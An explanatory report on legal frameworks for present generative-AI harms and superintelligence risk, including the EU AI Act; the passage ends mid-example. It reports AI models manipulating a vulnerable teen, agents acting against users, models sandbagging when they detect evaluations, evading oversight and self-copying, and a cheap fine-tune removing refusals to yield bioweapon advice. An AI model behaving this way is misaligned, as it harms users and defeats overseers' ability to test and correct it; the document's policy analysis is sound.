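# Legal Frameworks for Present Generative AI Harms and Future Superintelligence Risks

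## Present harms, superintelligence and the legal tools for each

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, which runs on Elon Musk's social network X. The same models increasingly work as agents that carry out a long series of steps towards a user's goal, such as running programs or searching the web. Superintelligence, which no one has built, is AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Generative AI already harms people, and courts and regulators address those harms with both old and new laws. Governments have also begun writing rules for systems that could surpass people and escape their control.

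The word "superintelligence" can mislead because since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, including today's chatbots. The company that makes Grok, formerly xAI, now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. The technical sense is much narrower. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay on how far AI skepticism can reasonably go, uses the word for systems that would far surpass the most capable people in nearly all kinds of mental work.

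### Present harms

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show real people undressed or in sexual poses. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from December 31, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, sampled 20,000 images and estimated a total of just over three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children. Its category was wider, covering men and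 children as well as women, and swimwear as well as sexual poses. The figure for children is rough because it extrapolates from 101 images in the sample. Both totals far exceed the 43,000 videos that one of the largest deepfake forums held at its peak in 2023.

Conversations with chatbots have also preceded deaths. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee that his son Adam, aged 16, took his own life in April 2025 after ChatGPT "spent months coaching him towards suicide." Adam's parents sued OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT's own replies mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that the chatbot cut him off from his family by presenting itself as the only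 one who understood him. These are allegations rather than court findings, but if the flagging allegation is true, OpenAI had the warning signs in its own records while the conversations continued.

The damage from false voting information is less visible. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates on voting questions differed widely between services, with Claude erring in one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case,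 Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The study measured only the quality of the answers, and nobody knows how many people lost the chance to vote because of a bad one.

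### Feared harms and the forecasts

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way people cannot readily stop. In the extreme version, AI systems with their own aims take control and humans cannot regain it. Smaller versions already appear in lawsuits. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, chiefly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also raise the issue of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or work against the user's intention, and that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

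Lawmakers also worry that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Someone who wants to cause mass casualties this way usually lacks specialist training, and a sufficiently capable model could make up for much of that lack. In this case, the danger comes from the person using the AI, which does what it is asked.

Extreme concentration of power could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner and nobody built a weapon. Governments and companies have always needed soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did these people's work, its owner would need them far less.

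Legislatures may not be able to leave all this for later, because many forecasters now expect superintelligence in much less than fifty years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10 for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the shortest of the prominent forecasts. The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and is close to superintelligence as defined above, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

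Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From this they derive a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They then extended recent trends in several ways. A straight line through the recent pace of progress puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027, while a curve fitted to what AI developers report about their own productivity puts it in mid-2028. Their analysis therefore depends heavily on one estimate, with a wide range, about one company. The group published in a hurry and has not settled why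 its earlier model underestimated the speed-up.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040. He gave this estimate in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The two differ mostly over recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI with little or no human work. In a "software-only singularity", this loop would continue even with a fixed supply of computer chips, because better AI would find more efficient ways to use them, and it might produce many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stopped. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak for high confidence and puts its probability over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

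The gap between 2040 and 2027 is narrower than it looks, because "full automation" presumably includes physical work, which the AI Futures Project's milestones largely leave out. Both men also estimated the chance that a runaway of this kind will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and their figures were about 20% and over 50%. Even a 20% chance of something that large within little more than two years is not remote by the standards governments apply to floods or reactor accidents. Patel (2026) has also moved towards the shorter dates, having thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Congress has started to hear the case directly. The AI Futures Project lists testimony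 that Kokotajlo gave on September 30, 2026, to the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management.

### Six legal tools

Governments have six main tools against these harms, and the tools differ first of all in how early they act.

A prohibition applies earlier than other legal tools because it bans building a certain kind of system at all, through a national statute or an international treaty. Building the system is itself the offense, so nobody has to prove an injury. However, the drafter has to describe something that does not yet exist. A treaty also needs verification, a way for states to check that the others are complying.

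Under licensing, a developer may build a model but may not release or use it without prior government approval. The effectiveness of licensing depends on which act requires the license. A superhuman AI researcher would first work inside the company that made it, which lawyers call internal deployment. A license required only for public release would come too late to cover that use.

Binding safety standards let a developer proceed without prior approval if it meets set requirements, which outside auditors check. The requirements might cover testing before release, safeguards against misuse, or protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia alleges that most major developers built their products so that they could not make sexualized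 images, and that Grok's developer chose not to. A company can drop a safeguard that is only an industry custom. A binding standard requiring the safeguard would have let a regulator step in before users altered anyone's photograph.

Disclosure duties are less demanding. A developer must publish its safety plans, report test results or notify the authorities of serious incidents, but the law lets it decide how safe to be. What it publishes can later be used against it in court. Virginia claims that the Musk companies misrepresented their safeguards, and Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge in the eight suits against OpenAI is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Both allegations rely on a gap between what a company told the public and what it did, and disclosure duties produce more statements that courts can check for such a gap.

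Liability is a duty to pay for harm, which a court decides after the harm occurs. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, more than ten months after the flood of Grok images. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, the return of any profits, and an order against further violations. Well-advised companies anticipate such costs, so the threat of liability can influence them before anyone sues. Liability works best when people know they were harmed and can show who caused it. Adam Raine's parents can argue that they are in that position, but a voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot may never find out why. And if an AI system caused deaths on the scale that the forecasters fear, the damages could exceed everything the developer owned.

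Criminal law can punish people who misuse an AI system, usually after the harm is done, though it can also reach attempts. SpaceX Super Intelligence prefers this tool. Rankin reports that the company, in its reply to the lawsuits, blamed "bad actors" for the images and called for the prosecution of people who try to make them. Virginia blames the product's design for the same images. These accounts can both be true, but choosing between them partly determines whom the law should target. Criminal punishment of misuse does little where no user meant any harm, as with the wrong deadline in Michigan or an agent that ignores its instructions.

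### Compute thresholds

The tools that act early share a practical problem. Someone has to say which models they cover before anyone knows what those models can do. Legislators usually aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and many draw the line with a compute threshold: the law applies once a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, to train a model. A simple approximation gives the number:

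training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it learns from. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change to make the next prediction better. (Some models use only a part of their parameters for any one token, and for those only that part counts.)

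Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act but a little over a third of California's 10^26 threshold. To reach California's threshold without making the model larger, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

Developers and regulators like training compute as a measure because they can calculate it before training begins. But it measures the effort put into training, which is an imperfect guide to ability. If the software-only singularity that Kokotajlo expects took place, AI would improve enormously on a fixed stock of chips, and models far more capable than today's might need no more operations to train. Training compute is even less useful against present harms, since it does not show whether a chatbot gives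 the right registration deadline for Michigan.

Lawmakers and legal scholars face three questions. Can one body of law address both the harms generative AI causes now and the risks of superintelligence? Which regulatory designs have governments and researchers proposed for each? How does rivalry between states, especially the United States and China, affect the chance of an international agreement?

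## The dispute over one body of law or several

People who ask whether one body of law can handle both today's AI harms and superintelligence may mean different things by "one body of law". Some mean a single statute with a single regulator, while others would accept several statutes that share a few duties, such as reporting accidents. Four positions cover most of the debate. Some people want separate laws for separate harms. Others want to regulate AI as a technology, whatever people use it for. A third group wants stronger defenses throughout society, with no rules premised on superintelligence. A fourth doubts that laws written for people could govern superintelligent agents at all.

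### Separate laws for separate harms

State legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", but in *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) find that label too vague to be useful. They divide the harms from using AI into six categories: disinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Journalists have described two very different statutes as landmark AI laws. Colorado's AI Act deals with discrimination by automated systems, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Curl and Rozenshtein, who say they advocate no particular policy, expect that legislatures will need many bills. A legislator who took the two statutes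 for versions of the same thing might try to pass one comprehensive bill instead.

Each category of harm poses a different obstacle, and solving one does little to solve the others. Laws against deceptive election deepfakes conflict with the right to free speech, and federal courts have blocked such laws in Hawaii and California. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so legislators who want to ban biased decisions have to choose among them. With psychological harm, the company suspected of causing it often holds the only data that could show whether it did.

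The harms also differ in when the law can usefully act. Prevention suits harms that nobody can undo, or that happen too fast for a court. But it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and because the technology has so many uses, they may restrict much harmless activity. Responding afterwards lets courts and regulators learn from real cases, but people are hurt in the meantime. To decide who should pay, Curl and Rozenshtein start from the "least-cost avoider", tort law's term for whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That is probably the developer or the company offering the chatbot when the harm comes from a mistake, such as the wrong registration deadline in Michigan, but it may be the user when the misuse is deliberate.

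These tests distinguish some harms from others, but they do not separate today's harms from the risks of superintelligence. So many Grok images appeared so quickly that no lawsuit could have stopped them, and no court can remove every copy, so this present harm, like superintelligence, calls for prevention. The scheme also has no separate category for superintelligence. It lists California's frontier statute under security threats, along with phishing emails. The scheme supports having many laws, but it does not show that future risks need their own body of law.

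In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) also favor separate rules, because of how the technology works. Predictive AI learns one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan, and an evaluator can check it against past cases with known outcomes. A generative language model learns by filling in missing words across vast amounts of text, and people use it for tasks its developer did not anticipate. The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use raises different concerns. A rule covering all these uses can be based only on what they have in common, usually a technical property such as training compute. Wang, Barocas and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would rather regulate particular uses and their consequences.

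They cite EU legislation on genetically modified crops as a warning. It covered plants that scientists had altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and got commercially useful crops outside the rules, possibly with equal or greater risks. An AI developer could similarly avoid a compute threshold by finding a method that reaches the same ability with less compute.

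Even so, they would accept rules aimed at the technology itself if rules about uses are impractical for the risk, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits outweigh the harm it does. They consider catastrophic harm, including loss of control, a candidate because a remedy afterwards may come too late. They also suggest requiring image generators to block intimate images of real people. The exception therefore covers both a disaster that may never happen and the kind of harm that Grok's users caused last winter. It depends on whether a rule about uses would work, and the timing of the harm is only one factor in that.

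### A common source of harm

Those who argue for shared law point out that the same systems can produce both kinds of harm. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin proposed regulating AI as a technology, from research and training onwards, as well as in its applications. They open with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a language model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. After the researchers spent about $200 on further training, the model gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that getting the instructions is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. A law that covered only applications would reach only the person who misused the model, and by then many people might have copies.

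Arbel and colleagues also cite an accident at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever people rated worst. The raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. Explicit text is a familiar problem for regulators of chatbots, but the cause of this accident, a system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, is what people fear from superintelligence. Arbel and colleagues think such an event should count as a major accident.

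They want regulators to review an AI system's design, objectives, training and testing, and to approve the system before development and deployment. An applicant for a license might have to show that its system is safe, accurate and nondiscriminatory. One process could deal with present and future risks together, and might catch harms that no legislator had thought of. Licensing is more practical when there are fewer developers, and even Wang, Barocas and colleagues observe that only a few companies build the large models that everyone else relies on.

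Arbel and colleagues call the choice between immediate and long-term risks a false one. They argue that laws against present harms give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear, and that fear of catastrophe can win support for rules that also protect people from discrimination. They concede that legislatures may also pass separate laws against specific problems, such as AI fraud or self-improving AI. Their shared law is thus a common base that specialized statutes can supplement, which brings their position closer to Curl and Rozenshtein's than it first appears.

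A deeper disagreement is over how to act under uncertainty. For plausible catastrophes, Arbel and colleagues favor maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Suppose that unregulated AI would probably bring great wealth but might end in extinction, while licensing would bring less wealth and rule extinction out. Under maximin, licensing is the right choice whether the chance of extinction is 50% or 1%. This is a powerful argument for caution about superintelligence, but it does not help lawmakers decide how strict a rule on voter information should be. For present harms, they still need to weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way, even if the same statute also covers superintelligence.

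Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, proposes a milder approach, a cost-benefit analysis that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples include AI models for drug discovery that, once adapted, designed 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can foresee a technology's social effects early in its life, and changing the technology is slow and expensive once those effects are plain. Regulators therefore need information early, and Kolt suggests they could measure the abilities of leading systems, make developers audit and report on their own systems, or protect and reward employees who disclose dangers.

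Such tools could address both kinds of harm, but not equally well. Whistleblower protection adapts most easily, since the same law can protect an engineer who reports that a company ignored suicide warnings and one who reports that an agent escaped its test environment. The usefulness of incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. A duty limited to mass casualties would not have required OpenAI to report the warning signs that Adam Raine's parents say it had. Evaluations are less dependable. Wang, Barocas and colleagues argue that tests of a general-purpose model reveal little about any particular use, because later training and prompting can change how the model behaves.

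Kolt also wants regulators to combine strategies that are unlikely to fail together, which counts against putting everything into one law. If a single compute threshold determined which models every duty covered, a badly chosen threshold would make all the protections fail at once.

The idea of shared measures predates ChatGPT. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people with either concern agree on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them. For example, someone worried about harm to teenagers and someone worried about human extinction could both support whistleblower protection. Their agreement would come under strain when a new agency had to decide whether to assign investigators to companion chatbots or research agents.

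### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not think policy should be based on the prospect of superintelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread through it. According to Curl and Rozenshtein's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should mostly respond to harms as they appear, while reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. They have also argued that "AI safety is not a model property." A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, so a restriction on the model either misses the fraud or blocks the marketing. An email provider has more information because it can see who is sending what to whom.

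Laws that do not mention AI can provide resilience. Wang, Barocas and colleagues trace the steps from a malicious idea to a biological attack. The attacker needs biological data, hazardous materials, a laboratory, and the skill to grow and spread an organism. Governments can screen orders for the materials, license researchers who handle dangerous agents, and enforce laboratory security. These checks work whether the attacker's advice came from a chatbot or a textbook. They would be less effective if AI found a route that used ordinary materials, or if it did much of the skilled work itself.

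The main advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on a forecast, since better laboratory security is worth having whether superintelligence arrives in 2028, in 2040 or never. The approach also overlaps with the case for shared law. Incident reports help regulators respond to harm quickly, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite Narayanan and Kapoor in support of them. The two camps disagree about licensing and other attempts to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

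The approach is weakest in assuming that AI will spread slowly. Electricity spread slowly partly because owners had to rebuild their factories around it, and hospitals and courts may well be slow to adopt AI. A company that uses its own models for its own research faces few such delays. METR's uncertain estimate of faster progress at Anthropic concerns this kind of use. Recursive self-improvement could happen inside one company while the rest of the economy was still learning to use older chatbots. Some dangers may also have no good defense. Curl and Rozenshtein generally prefer strengthening defenses to restricting abilities, but they make an exception for nuclear weapons, against which only restriction works. An AI system that humans could not switch off might be another exception.

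### When AI agents use and write the law

The other three positions assume that law governs people and the organizations they run. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers what happens when AI agents take on legal roles themselves. A startup founder might hand the work to a team of agents, where one collects market data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes glowing financial forecasts for investors. These agents may breach a website's terms, infringe a patent or commit fraud, so in practice they are subjects of law, although they lack legal personhood. They use the law when they sign a contract or demand a refund. They can also help make it, as in 2023, when the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written.

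Rules written for people fit AI agents badly. Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with that of a "reasonable person", and most crimes require a "guilty mind". Lawyers could try to define a reasonable robot, or tell developers to build agents that never act in ways that would be unlawful for a human. Punishment is harder to adapt. Fines deter people who want money, but nobody knows what would deter a superintelligent agent, and humans might be unable to disable one.

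Kolt sees a possible solution in agents that treat the law as binding whether or not anyone can punish them, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. Whether developers can build such agents is an open question, and checking would be difficult because AI systems often recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluations therefore become less informative as systems become more capable. This is a second weakness of evaluations, which the case for shared law relies on.

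Agents that draft or enforce rules could also be lenient with themselves. Anthropic has already invited several Claude models to contribute to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behavior, and it credits them as co-authors. A legislature of very fast agents could change the law more quickly than people could read it.

Kolt also raises the best counterargument. Corporations and governments have long had powers that no individual has, and corporations shape the laws that govern them, yet the law still regulates both, with mixed success. The problem is also worse for some rules than for others. A duty to get a license before training a model falls on a company, whose executives and shareholders do fear penalties, and it works as long as the company controls the model. A rule that applies only after an agent has done wrong needs someone a court can hold responsible. Kolt's analysis therefore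 strengthens the case for acting early but does little to decide between one statute and several.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The dispute over whether to have one body of law or several is partly about which risks deserve attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, disputes this view. If the editorial is right, adding provisions on superintelligence to a law on present harms could weaken that law.

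Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them uniform. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

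The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
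| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 3, participants in every group still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is consistent with distraction, but its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and Study 3 did not replicate it. A 95% interval calculated from Study 3's published coefficient and P value runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as 0.42. However, Study 3 included no Britons, so the fall has not been retested in British participants, who made up half of Study 2's sample.

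*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the findings, says the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments cannot show what happens in a legislature. Participants could rate both kinds of risk as high without choosing between them, whereas a committee that uses a hearing for superintelligence cannot use it for deepfakes. Study 2 also measured support for AI policies, but the article's main text does not report the results. Lobbying could also distract legislators without changing voters' minds. Arbel and colleagues accuse Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of acknowledging catastrophic risks while lobbying against many forms of meaningful regulation in the short term. A better test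 would follow legislatures over time to see whether those that took up superintelligence then passed fewer laws on present harms or gave less money to enforcing them.

Fear of catastrophe also may not bring the political momentum that Arbel and colleagues hope for. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, while messages about lost jobs and damaged mental health do raise concern. If they are right, most of the public support for a joint law would come from concern about present harms.

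### Five questions for any framework

The dispute suggests five questions to ask of any statute, lawsuit or treaty that claims to deal with AI harms.

1. Which harms does it name? A law may list present harms, catastrophic ones or both, and its definitions decide whether one death counts as an incident or only a thousand.
2. What triggers it? Common triggers are a compute threshold, a particular use and an injury.
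3. Whom does it bind? It may bind the developer, the company that offers the product, the user, or a supplier of chips or biological materials. For autonomous agents, it matters whether some person or company remains answerable.
4. Does it act before harm occurs? If so, it matters whether it can stop a dangerous project or only make the developer publish its plans.
5. Does it reach internal deployment, or only models released to the public?

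## The European Union's AI Act: one statute for both

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024, is the fullest attempt so far to deal with present harms and catastrophic risks in one statute, though it does not mention superintelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 as a product-safety law organized by use, with strict rules for software that, for example, ranks job applicants. ChatGPT, which appeared after the proposal, was not built for any particular use and fitted none of the categories, so in 2023 legislators added rules for the models behind such products. The older part of the Act resembles the use-by-use regulation that Wang, Barocas and colleagues prefer, while the newer part is closer to regulating AI as a technology, which Arbel and colleagues defend.

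### Five layers of rules

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product, such as a chatbot, built on a model. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market, even if the company is based outside the EU. Other duties fall on the deployer, a person or organization that uses the system professionally. The table lists the maximum fines for large companies, which are the fixed sum or the percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

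| Layer | Trigger | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A banned purpose or effect | Provider and deployer | February 2025; December 2, 2026, for sexual deepfakes | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk uses (Article 6) | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Provider and deployer | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
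| Disclosure (Article 50) | A chatbot conversation or synthetic content | Provider and deployer | August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| All general-purpose models (Article 53) | The ability to do many different tasks | Model provider | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Models with systemic risk (Articles 51 and 55) | Abilities on a par with the most advanced models | Model provider | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |

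Article 5 bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation and the unfair scoring of citizens. The Act permits high-risk uses but regulates them. A company that sells software for hiring or education must manage the risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Most of this software is predictive AI, but the rules would also cover a generative model if someone sold it for ranking applicants.

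Article 50 deals with deception. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main duties: chatbots must identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious to the user, deepfakes must carry labels, and synthetic content must carry marks that software can detect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes several experts who doubt that labels do enough. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface points out that AI can persuade people who know they are talking to a machine. Telling users that a chatbot is AI would probably have done little about the conversations that Adam Raine's parents describe. It would not help a voter in Michigan either, since a chatbot can identify itself correctly and still give the wrong deadline. The Act contains no general duty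 to answer such questions accurately.

Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

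Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this top layer if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the presumption would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new statute. These powers make it harder to avoid the rules by training with less compute, but they work only if the Commission finds out about such a model in time.

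### How loss of control entered the law

The Act's binding text uses the term "systemic risk", which is broader than loss of control, a risk no article names. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

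Recital 110 connects this definition to advanced AI. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides courts, but creates no duties. This one mentions the problem of keeping a model aligned with human intentions, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions biological weapons, discrimination and disinformation.

The detail comes from a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission and published on July 10, 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." It also lists possible sources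 of risk, including a model's ability to evade oversight, improve itself and automate AI research, which together come close to describing recursive self-improvement.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the listed examples include sexual images of children, intimate images of adults without their consent, and damage to public mental health. One definition is therefore supposed to cover both Grok's images and an uncontrollable machine, but it suits the machine better. Many image generators far less capable than a frontier model can undress a person in a photograph, so a developer could argue that this harm is not "specific to" the most advanced abilities. That may be one reason the EU later dealt with sexual deepfakes through a ban that does not depend on how capable the model is.

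The evaluation group Apollo Research objects that policymakers have to act on loss of control without a shared, usable understanding of what it means. The Code's definition leaves open, for example, whether a provider should count a momentary loss of control, as when an agent ignores one instruction but stops at the next. Apollo has proposed classifying loss of control by degree.

### From identifying a risk to deciding whether to proceed

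The Code sets out how a provider with a new frontier model should get from a list of risks to a decision. The steps for loss of control are as follows.

1. The provider writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy. The framework defines levels of risk, or tiers, in terms of what a model can do. A tier might begin, for instance, where a model can copy itself to another computer without help. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.
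2. It works out scenarios in which people could lose control of the new model.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators normally take part, and a provider that uses none has to justify this.
4. It compares the results with its tiers and leaves a safety margin for error, including the possibility that the tests failed to bring out everything the model can do.
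5. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model, and assesses the risk again.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, at the latest when the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, with an interim one in its place.

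CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes the core of this process as a loop that the provider repeats until every risk is acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable", so the provider chooses and applies its own risk tiers and safety margins. The provider also needs no permission to launch a model, which makes this a safety standard with disclosure rather than a licensing system. The AI Office can challenge the provider's reasoning, but it may not see the full argument until the model is already available to the public.

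The Code counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. It also calls on providers to measure and reduce a model's ability to evade oversight. Whether providers can do this reliably is a scientific question that the Code cannot settle.

### One model, two incidents

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion has released the 400-billion-parameter model in Europe, together with its own chatbot, which can edit pictures. In January 2027 a user uploads a photograph of a colleague, asks the chatbot to undress her, and gets a realistic nude image.

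*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Since December 2, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it intended the system for this, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. One image that slipped past good safeguards would not be a violation, but the provider would probably be in violation if any user could get the same result by typing a simple request.

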